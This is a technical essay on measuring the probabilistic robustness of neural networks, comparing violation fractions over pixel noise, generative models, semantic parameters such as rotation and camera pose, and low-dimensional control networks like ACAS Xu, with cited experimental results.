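A curved manifold may need more balls than a flat one, but even with 10^300 times as many, the MNIST tube would fill at most 10^-98 of the box. If k for CIFAR-10 were 260 instead of 26, the bound would still be 10^-2085. In two dimensions, a curve of length 3 with a margin of 0.05 on each side fills about 30% of the unit square.

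Suppose a digit reader should name the digit for every image in the MNIST tube and answer "no digit" everywhere else. A network that always answers "no digit" is wrong about every digit, yet its violation fraction v is at most 10^-398. A second network that reads every digit correctly but labels all static as a seven has a v of practically 1, so ranking by v would place it below the network that recognizes no digits.

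If the network cannot answer "no digit", the fraction is no better, because static has no correct digit label. Ding and colleagues suggest treating the labels of such images as close to uniformly random. With ten classes, every network would then be wrong on about 90% of the box, however well it classifies digits.

### Noise around an image mostly leaves the manifold

The local box at least has a real image at its centre. Near that image, the manifold is roughly a flat k-dimensional surface. Uniform noise spreads its squared length evenly over all n input dimensions, so on average a share k/n of that squared length lies along the manifold.

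| Uniform noise in a box of radius ε | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 16.2ε | 32ε | 224ε |
| Part along the manifold | 2.1ε | 2.9ε | 3.8ε |
| Share of the squared length | 1.7% | 0.85% | 0.029% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, random noise moves an image a total of about 0.09 across the 26 natural directions. Brightening the whole image by eight grey levels, which the same box allows, moves it 1.74. A small v is therefore mainly evidence about how the network handles graininess, and it reveals very little about natural variation such as lighting or pose, even when that variation fits inside the box.

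### Do real images concentrate like uniform ones?

Theorems about concentration of measure imply that most points drawn uniformly at random are close to a violation. Whether most images are also close to a violation depends on how images are distributed, and several groups have tested this.

Ding and colleagues illustrate how unusual uniform data are with an example in which an image's correct label depends on whether its average brightness is above one half. For uniformly drawn images with 3,072 values, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.0052, so changing every value by up to 8/255 can flip the label of all but about 2 in a billion of them. Real photographs range from night scenes to snowfields, and few have an average brightness that close to one half.

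They also derive a limit for any classifier. Suppose the inputs are uniform in the box and a perfectly accurate classifier divides them into ten equally common classes. For each class, the other nine fill 90% of the box. Expanding that 90% by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 enlarges it to at least

Φ(0.5·√(2π) + Φ⁻¹(0.9)) = 99.4%,

so at most 0.6% of the box is safe inside any one class. Over ten classes that adds up to about 6%, and an attacker can flip the other 94%.

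Ding and colleagues then rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white and trained a network with Wong and Kolter's provable method. Its clean accuracy was 97.65%, and the proof guaranteed that it would fail on at most 3.00% of test digits under L∞ attack. With the original grey pixels, the same method could only guarantee a failure rate of at most 37.70%. They leave open which geometric property explains the contrast with uniform data, but robustness is possible for rounded digits because any change of less than 0.5 per pixel leaves each pixel closer to its original value than to the other one, so rounding restores the digit exactly. A classifier can put its boundaries in the wide gaps between the corners of the box, which contain no rounded digits but would be filled by uniform data.

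A second comparison uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pictures of clothing, and a version Ding and colleagues made that shows only the edges. The edge pictures contain less information, and accuracy with standard training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%. But with PGD training, accuracy under attack was higher on the edges, at 86.6% compared with 65.3% on the original pictures. Both datasets have 784 pixels, so the dimension of the box cannot explain the difference.

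### A bound that includes the density of the data

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extend the limit for uniform data to other distributions. They describe each class by a probability density on the pixel box and write U for the highest value of that density. If the classifier assigns the class at most half of the box, then a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε with probability at least

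1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For uniform images U is 1, its smallest possible value, and the probability at ε = 1 is 99.97%. Real images are far more concentrated. If all digits lie in the MNIST tube, whose volume is at most 10^-398, then U is at least 10^398, and the bound stays below zero, where it is uninformative, until ε reaches about 12. The typical distance from one class of MNIST digits to the others is about 7.3 by Ding and colleagues' figures, so the theorem is informative only for changes long enough to turn one digit into another.

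If images lie exactly on a manifold, their volume is zero and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding noise to every pixel, which gives the data a positive volume. Noise of length 1 produces roughly a tube of radius 1, so the calculation for MNIST already includes this step. Even with the noise, the theorem is informative only for very large perturbations.

They agree that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of pixels, and support this with a thought experiment called big MNIST. If each pixel of a digit becomes a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels, the image has four times as many values and twice the Euclidean length. They prove that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier also doubles, so relative to the image's length, the digits are just as hard to protect as before.

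The violation fraction does not have this stability. Suppose a flat boundary gives a digit classifier v = 0.1% in some L∞ box, and a version for the larger images averages each block and then runs the original classifier. The L∞ distance to the nearest violation stays the same, but averaging partly cancels the noise in each block and halves its standard deviation. This lowers v to about 3 in 10 billion, which makes the classifier look millions of times safer.

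Shafahi and colleagues compared 56 by 56 MNIST digits (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) avoids the question of which images are natural by proving a bound over the space of all images, and presents this generality as an advantage over bounds for image manifolds. But the bound counts images by volume, so any exception that covers more than 10^-398 of the box could contain the entire MNIST tube.

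### Measuring concentration from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to measure directly how concentrated a dataset is. Their question is how small an attacker's success rate could be if a classifier makes errors on at least a share α of the data. In symbols, they look for the error region E that minimises

P(an image is within ε of E), subject to P(an image is in E) ≥ α.

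If even the best region has almost every image nearby, no classifier with that error rate can be robust.

With finitely many images, a contorted region can stay away from every sample and still be close to most new images, so searching over all possible regions would be misleading. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore restrict the search to simple regions. For L∞ attacks, E is everything outside a set of boxes. Expanding E by ε shrinks each box by ε on every side, so the program only has to count the images left inside the smaller boxes. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together at suitable rates.

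For most settings on the image benchmarks, they found a large gap between the limit set by concentration and the results of the best robust networks, so concentration alone does not explain why those networks are vulnerable. They caution that their search only shows that a robust error region exists. A training method may be unable to find a classifier whose errors lie there.

They cite an earlier figure from Gilmer and colleagues, who also looked for an isolated region in MNIST in their work on adversarial spheres and found one that contains 1% of the images and is on average 6.59 away from the others. If the 784 pixels were uniform and independent, at least half of all images would be within 0.93 of *any* region with 1% of the volume. MNIST is about seven times less concentrated by this measure, and perhaps more, because a better search could find a more isolated region.

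*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses half-spaces for the same purpose. A half-space is simple to expand because its flat boundary just moves by ε. For Gaussian data, the region of a given probability that gains the least probability when expanded is a half-space.

### When unnatural inputs count

Static is a realistic input for a camera with a broken sensor. If the network is required to reject static, a uniform draw from the whole box is a reasonable test, and about 4,600 draws without a violation show with 99% confidence that v is below 0.1%. Noise around an image is also realistic, so sampling it is a reasonable test if the network is required to handle it. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* lists white noise in sensors, constant vibration, temperature drift and unsophisticated attackers who try random perturbations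 as sources.

An attacker also has no reason to stay on the manifold, and Shafahi and colleagues note that attacks often begin with a small random step off it. If a network can answer "don't know", it can avoid labelling most of the box, and the theorem no longer applies. But an attacker can still make the network useless by pushing images into the "don't know" region. A security test should therefore include unnatural inputs, but it has to search for them as an attacker would.

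For inputs that arise in ordinary use, there are at least four alternatives to a uniform distribution.

### Images from a generator

A generative model g turns a short list z of random numbers, usually normally distributed, into an image. The violation probability is then

P(g(z) violates the property),

which a program can estimate by drawing many z and running the network on the resulting images. The number of pixels no longer matters directly. The generated images fill none of the pixel box's volume, but they have probability 1.

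Concentration theorems also apply to generated images. Suppose moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. If the network is wrong on a share μ of generated images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of them are within −L·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite earlier work that derives such bounds for generators with a small L, and Diochnos and colleagues note that a smooth generator could turn their theoretical attacks into attacks on real data.

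For MNIST, L is probably not small. The isolated region found by Gilmer and colleagues is 6.59 from the other digits on average, while the inequality allows at most 2.33L for a region with 1% of the probability. A generator that reproduced this distance would need an L of at least 2.8. For an error rate of 0.1%, the bound would then be at least 8.7, which is more than the typical distance between classes.

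The violation probability is relevant only to the extent that the generator matches the real inputs. An image the generator cannot produce has probability zero, so the test will never include it. BigGAN takes 128 input numbers, so its pictures form a set of at most 128 dimensions, even if real photographs vary in more ways. The distribution of the generator's input z is also a modelling choice, and changing it changes the violation probability.

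### Programs that describe meaningful inputs

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, object to sampling uniformly from the whole input space because it does not correspond to meaningful regions, and the counterexamples found this way may not be meaningful either. They instead propose a probabilistic program that takes a class label and produces an example of that class through a hierarchy of random choices, some of which depend on others. Experts can build domain knowledge into the program's structure, and its remaining parameters are learned from examples.

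Their experiment used an existing program that draws handwritten characters from 50 classes, resized to 28 by 28 pixels. They tested one of the most accurate networks on Omniglot, a dataset of such characters. They drew characters from the program, added uniform noise in an L∞ box around each one, and estimated v separately for each character. The resulting curve shows, for every threshold t, the share of characters with v at or below t.

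Running multi-level splitting on every character would take too long, so Li and colleagues used it on 60. They also drew 200 noisy copies of each of 800 characters and calculated v for each character from the average and standard deviation of the score s, assuming that s is roughly normal under noise. They then corrected these values with a regression fitted to the splitting results. Each method in the table ran for about two hours.

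| Method | Characters | v ≤ 10^-5 | v ≤ 10^-10 | v ≤ 10^-15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 96.7% | not measurable | not measurable |
| Splitting only | 70 | 94.9% | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Splitting and regression | 800 | 95.0% | 86.4% | 73.5% |

Over 30 repetitions, the combined method's results had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points at the first threshold and 2.8 at the last. The results are therefore repeatable, but the two more advanced methods could share an error. Their splitting algorithm took only 10 random steps per level, while Webb and colleagues needed about 250 for acceptable accuracy on MNIST images of the same size, so the figures for 10^-15 are uncertain.

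The experiment also counts a violation whenever noise changes the network's predicted class, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A character therefore counts as robust if the network assigns it the same wrong class with and without noise.

The program makes the centre of each box realistic, but images are still drawn uniformly within the box. Noise around a realistic character has the same weakness as noise around a test image, so even v = 10^-15 does not rule out a violation nearby. The method also needs someone to write a good program, which is easier for handwriting because people produce characters from a few strokes. A street scene would need a far more complicated description.

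### Operational profiles

Generators and programs aim to produce plausible inputs. An operational profile adds how often each kind of input occurs in use. The idea comes from software reliability engineering. As Zhao describes it, researchers have approximated the profile from data after dividing the input space into cells. If p_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and v_i is the violation fraction around inputs there, the overall failure probability is

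p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Suppose a traffic camera has three kinds of input: clear days (90% of images, v = 10^-6), rain (9%, v = 10^-4) and night (1%, v = 10^-2). The overall failure probability is 0.011%. Giving the three kinds equal weight would produce an estimate of 0.34%, about 31 times too high. The 0.011% estimate is valid only while the mix of images stays the same. If the operator later uses the camera more at night, so that night images make up 10% and clear days 81%, the failure probability rises about ninefold although the network has not changed.

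Defining the cells is hard for images. Dividing up the range of every pixel creates far too many cells, nearly all of them without data. The cells have to come from a few summary features instead, and inputs in the same cell may not have similar failure rates. The perturbations within each cell also need their own input model. The studies that Zhao lists for this kind of global measure use noise in a box or ball, which can still be unrealistic even when the cell weights are realistic.

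### The worst of many noise distributions

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (ICML 2026) replaces the single assumed noise distribution with a set of admissible ones and reports the lowest probability of a correct answer over that set.

The estimator searches a family of Gaussian mixtures, which combine several normal distributions, for one that is unfavourable to the classifier. It samples noise on a small grid, enlarges it to image size by smooth interpolation and limits each change to the allowed radius. A small network sets the mixture's parameters, and training adjusts them for 50 epochs to bring the classifier as close as possible to a mistake. In different versions, the noise may depend on the image, its true label, both or neither.

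The table shows a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images it classifies correctly without noise. The mixtures have seven components.

| Perturbation | Radius 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Mixture, same for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| Mixture, depends on the label | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Mixture, depends on the image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
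| Mixture, depends on both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| PGD attack | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

At radius 16/255, uniform noise causes errors in fewer than 3% of cases, while the worst mixture causes them in 35%. Smoothness probably explains part of this gap. Interpolation gives neighbouring pixels similar changes, so the changes no longer cancel when the network averages over a patch. This reverses the big MNIST effect. The mixtures can also have nonzero means, so training may find a few harmful patterns and add a little randomness to them.

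The paper presents its estimates as conservative, but the table casts doubt on this. Noise that may depend on the image includes noise that does not, so the minimum over the larger family cannot be higher. The paper proves this, yet at every radius the measured value is higher when the noise may depend on the image. The search must therefore have missed worse distributions, which makes the network look more robust than it is. The main results use noise that depends on both image and label, which gives 76.29% at 16/255, although the label-only search found a distribution that gives 64.88%.

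This also affects comparisons between networks. Of the four CIFAR-10 networks tested at 16/255, the ResNet-18 ranks first under uniform noise but third by the new measure, where a ResNet-50 ranks first with 86.84%. That lead depends partly on the search, which normally uses image features from the network under test. When the search used features from the ResNet-18 instead, it found more damaging noise for the ResNet-50, whose score fell to 80.12%. The ResNet-50 still ranked first, but the gap between the best and worst networks shrank from 12 points to 5.

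The choice of admissible distributions also remains open. The paper suggests that they could represent all the noise a sensor might produce, but its estimator trains the mixture against the classifier without comparing it with recorded noise. Fitting the admissible set to recordings from the actual camera would make the minimum easier to interpret, if the recordings include the conditions in which the camera performs worst.

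## Does the fraction regain its meaning over a few semantic parameters?

Generators and probabilistic programs make realistic images, but the random numbers they start from often mean nothing to the person reading the result. A semantic family starts from quantities that people can name and measure, called semantic parameters, such as a rotation angle, a brightness level or the position of a camera. It is a function g that turns k such parameters, written together as θ, into an image g(θ). If Θ is the allowed range of the parameters, the violation fraction over this range is

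v = vol({θ in Θ : g(θ) violates the property}) / vol(Θ).

The network still receives thousands of pixel values, but the fraction now has only k dimensions.

### Rotated images have no pixel volume

The rotated and shifted versions of one MNIST digit depend on three parameters: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Dividing each parameter's range into N equal parts gives N³ cells. If the pixel values change at a limited rate with the parameters, the images from each cell fit into a ball of radius c/N for some constant c. Doubling N gives eight times as many balls, but each has 1/2^784 of the earlier volume, so the total volume shrinks by a factor of 2^781. Repeated doubling brings the total as close to zero as we like, so these images together have zero volume in pixel space.

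A network could misread every rotated copy of the digit without changing the pixel-based fraction. If a continuous network clearly misreads a copy, it also misreads slightly noisy versions of it, but these form only a thin layer, like the tube around the data manifold.

The usual small box around an image rarely contains its rotations. Even shifting a chessboard of single-pixel squares by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, argue that a pixel ball large enough to contain such transformed images also contains so many others that bounds over it are too loose to prove robustness.

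### A band of failing angles

Suppose rotations within ±30° and shifts within ±3 pixels are allowed, and a network fails whenever the angle is between 12.7° and 13.3°, whatever the shift. The failing band covers 0.6° of the 60° range, so v = 1%. The chance that 1,000 uniform random samples all miss it is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

A regular grid can do worse than random sampling. A grid with 31 angles and five values for each shift has 775 points, but its angles are 2° apart and the band lies between 12° and 14°, so it misses every failure. A set of 775 random samples would miss them all only about once in 2,400 attempts.

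With a limit on how fast the score can change, the grid can prove that the range contains no violation. Let s again be the highest wrong score minus the right one, and suppose it changes by at most 1 per degree and 1 per pixel of shift in each direction. Every point of the range is within 1° and 0.75 pixels each way of a grid point, so s is at most 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5 higher there than at that grid point. If s is below −2.5 at all 775 grid points, the network has no violation in the range. The network with the failing band cannot pass this test, because s is zero at the band's edge, only 0.7° from 12°, and so is at least −0.7 at 12°.

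If the highest score on the grid is slightly below −0.5, a grid five times as fine in every direction is enough. It has 66,591 points, which a small network can process quickly.

### Random guesses against gradients

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested nearly this range in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017). They allowed rotations up to 30° and shifts up to about 10% of the image's width (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10), and filled the empty space with black. They attacked each image by trying all 775 points of a grid, by taking the worst of ten random transformations, and by taking 200 gradient steps on the three parameters.

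| Accuracy with standard training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient attack | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Whole grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient attack did about as well as a single random guess, and ten guesses did far better. In the pixel box, by contrast, gradients made a standard CIFAR-10 network misclassify every image, while random noise did so for few. Engstrom and colleagues explain the difference by plotting the loss over angle and shift. The surface has many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck, and the angles at which an image is misclassified often form several separate intervals.

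The fraction over parameters describes an attacker's chance of success much better than the pixel fraction does. If 20% of the parameter range fails, ten random guesses have an 89% chance of finding at least one failure, and the known alternatives are to search a grid or make more guesses. On MNIST, about 10% of correctly classified digits fail on at least 20% of the grid.

As with pixel noise, the average hides differences between images. If every CIFAR-10 image failed on 39% of its transformations, fewer than 1% would survive ten guesses, but 20% did.

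The fraction also ranks these networks well. Engstrom and colleagues report random and grid accuracy for seven CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways, and for six networks each on MNIST and ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two accuracies is 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for MNIST and ImageNet. A high correlation is easier to get when networks differ widely, as most of these do, but the correlation is still 0.8 for the four CIFAR-10 networks trained on rotated images, whose random accuracies are within 1.5 points of one another. For the six adversarially trained networks in *PRBench*, the corresponding rank correlation for pixel noise was about −0.8.

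One defence uses the fraction directly by having the network classify several randomly transformed copies of its input and return the most common answer, much like randomized smoothing. Voting combined with training on the worst of ten random transformations raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3% to 82%. Without that training, voting can lower accuracy because it reinforces whichever answer is most common nearby. On MNIST, it lowered the standard network's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

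### What a 5% tolerance permits

*PRoA* uses a tolerance over transformation parameters instead of pixels. For each image, it samples transformations until it can determine whether more than 5% of them make the network fail. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend ran it on a ResNet-18 with standard training, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a 99.99% confidence level.

| Transformation | Correct on the whole grid | Certified: at most 5% fail | Correct after a random transformation |
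|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation within ±35° | 26.9% | 32.0% | 76.8% |
| Shift within ±30% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 89.6% |
| Scaling within ±30% | 45.4% | 67.1% | 86.9% |
| Hue within ±90° | 76.9% | 79.6% | 89.9% |
| Brightness and contrast within ±30% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 92.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 1.0% | 3.4% | 18.1% |

Results under the tolerant standard are only 2 to 22 percentage points higher than under the strict one. In the pixel box, by contrast, the network that Robey and colleagues trained met a 1% tolerance for most CIFAR-10 images but almost always failed under attack. The tolerance is much stricter for angles because 5% of a 70° range is only 3.5°. A network that fails on at most 3.5° of the range is close to correct everywhere, and a grid with steps of about a degree will probably find most of its failures.

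The network may misclassify some of the certified images. PRoA compares each prediction with the network's prediction for the original image, so a consistent wrong prediction can pass. This would explain why PRoA certified 96.4% of images against changes in saturation although only 93.9% were classified correctly after a random change. But PRoA also counts as a failure any change in the class probabilities of more than half the gap between the top two, even if the label stays the same.

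On four ImageNet networks, a decision took 4 to 71 seconds and, on average, 2,420 to 9,950 samples per image, depending on the network and the transformation. This is easily feasible, yet few researchers have measured the fraction over semantic parameters. Of the 15 estimators from 2019 to 2024 that Zhao lists, 12 use noise in pixel space and only two use semantic transformations.

### Objects in every possible pose

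Rendering software can also change the viewpoint. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 traffic-related objects, such as school buses and fire trucks, against a plain background. They set each pose by choosing random values for six parameters (three angles and three position coordinates). For the median object, Inception-v3, an ImageNet network of that period, classified only 3.09% of poses correctly.

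The same network classified 83.23% of the renders correctly when each object was shown in 36 views that are common in photographs. The models and the software were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of poses. The random sample includes buses on their roofs and objects far from the camera. Alcorn and colleagues say that assigning a class to an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task. The 97% failure rate on random poses therefore does not estimate the failure rate on the road.

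Failures also occur near correctly classified poses. Alcorn and colleagues started from 100 such poses per object and changed one parameter at a time to 100 random values. The smallest change that caused a failure was typically 8° of pitch or a shift of 2 pixels. The closest of 100 random angles on a full circle is on average nearly 2° from the starting angle, so the test could miss failures caused by smaller changes.

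In a separate test, the goal was to make the network give a chosen wrong answer. Random search succeeded in a median of 78% of attempts, compared with 92% for gradients estimated from small changes to the pose. With six parameters, gradients helped, but random search was still effective.

Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, used two parameters, so they could draw the results as a map. They rendered 100 shapes from all directions around the object and at elevations from 10° below the horizontal to directly overhead, in steps of 3°. The maps show "traps", small areas where the network fails, surrounded by views that it classifies with high confidence.

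To compare networks, Hamdi and Ghanem grew a rectangle around each of four starting views until the network's score dropped, then divided the rectangles' average area by the area of the map.

| Network | Average robust rectangle | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

Inception-v3 has the lowest ordinary error but also the smallest rectangles. Rectangle size depends on how the failing views are arranged as well as how many there are, so it differs from one minus the violation fraction. If narrow failing strips cut a map into ten equal pieces, the network may be right on 99% of the views, but no rectangle can cover more than a tenth of them. The search also checks the score mainly at the rectangle's corners, so it can miss a failing region in the middle.

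These experiments are from 2017 to 2022, and their figures should not be used for today's networks. The method still applies, because the share of poses or angles that fail is easy to measure even for a much larger network.

### Verifiers for angles and camera positions

A verifier can cover every angle in a range, including those between samples. DeepG, a tool from 2019, does this for rotation, shifts, scaling and shearing. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it treats one pixel as an image rotates:

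1. Calculate the pixel's value at several sampled angles and find the closest straight line that stays below all of them.
2. Find a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's true value and this line can change with the angle.
3. Use this limit to lower the line until it is below the true value at every angle in the range. Dividing the range into smaller intervals reduces how far the line has to move.
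4. Find a line above the pixel's value in the same way.

Together, the lines for all pixels bound a region that contains every rotated image. According to *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), DeepG passes this region to DeepPoly, a verifier that carries linear bounds through the network. If DeepPoly proves that the correct class scores highest throughout the region, the property holds for the whole range of angles. As with Wong and Kolter's method, a failed proof is inconclusive, here because the region also contains images that no rotation produces.

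The successors mostly improve speed and precision. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a verifier 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training, and applies it to a driving network. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who want to verify runway detection for aircraft, consider the verifier's bounds loose. Their tool, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that run on a graphics processor, for a speedup of up to 526 times.

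Durand and colleagues extend the approach to a moving camera. They use a homography, a formula that links two pictures of a flat surface, such as a road sign, taken from different positions. With it they bound each pixel's value over a range of camera movements, and they report weaknesses both in standard benchmark networks and in a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark for indoor scenes called MetaRoom, in which the camera shifts or turns slightly along one axis. This family of images has one parameter, but the specification gives only the lowest and highest value of every pixel, so the verifier receives a box with 5,376 dimensions. A proof for the box covers the family, but a violation fraction measured in the box would have all the problems of pixel volume.

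Such tools give a yes-or-no answer about an interval, but a user can combine the answers for several intervals to bound the fraction. If a user divides ±30° into 100 intervals of 0.6° and the verifier proves 93 of them safe, then v is at most 7%, with no sampling error. A lower bound requires intervals in which every angle is proven to fail. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* constructs such regions in the space of geometric parameters. For a buyer, "safe on at least 93% of the angles" with a list of the seven unproven intervals would be more useful than "not verified".

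### The range, the weights and the renderer

The range still affects the fraction, but much less than it does for pixels. Doubling all three ranges in the rotation example multiplies the volume by eight, so a fraction of 1% can fall no lower than 0.125%. In a CIFAR-10 box, doubling the radius can reduce the fraction by a factor of 2^3,072.

The weighting can matter more. Suppose a camera's tilt varies normally around zero with a standard deviation of 3°. The failing band around 13° then has a probability of about 7 in a million instead of 1%. But this distribution, unlike that of natural images, is easy to measure, because an engineer can record the camera's tilt for a month and draw a histogram.

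Random rotations in three dimensions have the same ambiguity that Bertrand found with random chords. Alcorn and colleagues drew each of the three angles uniformly, which does not make all orientations equally likely. Their method tips an object to within 10° of vertical in 11% of samples, compared with 1.5% if all orientations were equally likely. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) has a good remedy in its test of a robot's camera. It states the limits of a six-parameter box, with angles in degrees and shifts in millimetres, and releases the list of tested poses with the code so others can reweight them.

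Even with the right parameters, a generated image can differ from what a camera would record. A real camera that tilts captures more of the scene at the corners, whereas a program that rotates a photograph has to fill them. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on the bordered images. Accuracy under random transformations rose from 60.9% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 63.4% to 46.6% on ImageNet. Training with one way of filling the gaps and testing with another also lowered accuracy significantly. Durand and colleagues assume a flat scene, a known lens and nothing that moves in front of the surface as the viewpoint changes. Their guarantee covers the images their formula produces, and applies to real images only as far as these assumptions hold.

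A semantic family also leaves out pixel noise. Engstrom and colleagues found that the drops in accuracy from rotation and from L∞ attacks roughly add up, and an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks kept only 1.2% accuracy on the rotation grid, compared with 26.0% for standard training. Adding one noise parameter per pixel to the family would restore the original high-dimensional problem. It is better to measure the share of angles at which *some* small pixel change makes the network misclassify. This measure takes a proportion over the few parameters, where it is informative, and the worst case over the many pixels.

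### How many parameters are too many?

As with pixels, the number of samples needed to exclude a violation depends on the dimension, but the number needed to estimate a fraction does not. The next table uses the earlier bound for a score with limited steepness and assumes a violation so large that correcting the network's output requires changing some parameter by at least a tenth of its maximum. The last column gives the fraction for a flat boundary that weights all parameters equally and is half the maximum change away.

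| Parameters, k | Smallest possible fraction | Clean samples to exclude it, 95% confidence | Fraction with a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 24,000 | 7.0% |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10^-8 | 190 million | 1.6% |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10^-16 | 10^16 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 10^-65 | 3 × 10^65 | 10^-10 |

At the speed PRoA tested rotations on a ResNet-50, 24,000 samples take about a minute and 190 million take six days. A full camera pose has six parameters, so it is near the limit for a single image. A map reaches its limit sooner. Hamdi and Ghanem calculate that testing 180 values for each of eight parameters would require 1.1 × 10^18 runs of the network.

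The number of boxes grows the same way when a verifier splits parameter ranges, since halving six ranges gives 64 boxes and halving 12 gives 4,096. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), which certifies estimates of a camera's position, claims to cover the full six-dimensional space of poses and notes that related approaches do not. The general formula of Durand and colleagues has 12 parameters, six for the camera's original pose and six for its movement, but they restrict it to simpler scenarios, such as a change in yaw alone.

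## Is the fraction informative for control and tabular networks with few inputs?

Some networks receive only a few inputs, so they need no renderer to reduce the number of dimensions. The best-known are those of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that has become a standard verification benchmark. Each of its 45 networks has six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. The output is an advisory, such as a turn or "clear of conflict". The violation fraction v is much easier to measure for such a network than for an image classifier, but reading it as a failure rate still requires knowing how often each situation arises.

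### What changes with five inputs

As with semantic parameters, random samples are less likely to miss a region of violating inputs when the network has few inputs. Suppose the region covers a tenth of each input's range. With five inputs, the chance that a million samples all miss it is about 1 in 22,000. With 17 inputs, which is typical of a small robot controller, they will almost certainly all miss it.

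With few inputs, the input model also can't change the result as much. Suppose a system's inputs in use are spread evenly over one half of each input's range. All the violations could lie in that part of the region, so with k inputs the failure rate can be up to 2^k times v. If v is 0.01% and there are five inputs, the failure rate is at most 0.32%. With 17 inputs, 2^k times the same v exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the failure rate.

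| | 5 inputs | 8 inputs | 17 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share filled by a pocket with a tenth of each range | 10^-5 | 10^-8 | 10^-17 | 10^-784 |
| Growth in volume if every range widens by 10% | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 5.1 times | 3 × 10^32 times |
| Largest possible ratio of failure rate to v, if inputs keep to half of each range | 32 | 256 | 131,072 | 10^236 |

When a network has five inputs, an engineer can also fix three, plot the violations over the other two, and judge whether the failing situations matter.

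### Proved shares for parking and aircraft

Zhang and colleagues, whose parking network assigns points on a grid to four lots, prove a lower limit on the share of inputs that a network handles correctly. Their tool works as follows:

1. For each wrong answer, calculate a linear lower bound on the right answer's margin, as PROVEN does. Wherever all these bounds are positive, the network is certainly correct.
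2. These inequalities cut a polytope out of the input region.
3. If the polytope is too small, divide the region and repeat the procedure in each part, where the bounds fit more closely.
4. When a sampled estimate suggests that the polytopes fill the required share, calculate their exact volume. They don't overlap, so the volumes add up.

For the first parking lot, the requirement was 95%, and the tool proved 95.2% with two polytopes in under a second. A second test used VCAS, an aircraft system with four inputs that advises on climbing and descending. In this test, the user's aircraft climbs while another aircraft below it descends at a fixed rate, so the right advisory is "clear of conflict". The tool proved that the network gives this advisory in 90.8% of cases, using six polytopes and 5.6 seconds. Both figures are just above their targets because the tool stops once it reaches them. The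 true shares may be higher, so we can only conclude that v is at most 4.8% for the parking lot and 9.2% for the aircraft.

Exact volumes can be computed for these networks, but slowly. For nine VCAS networks, an earlier exact method took 106 minutes on average and described the correct region with 131 polytopes. An approximation took 11 seconds, used 12 polytopes and covered about 91% of that region. The exact method's running time grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons, and these networks have only 21, so having few inputs is not enough to make exact volumes practical to compute.

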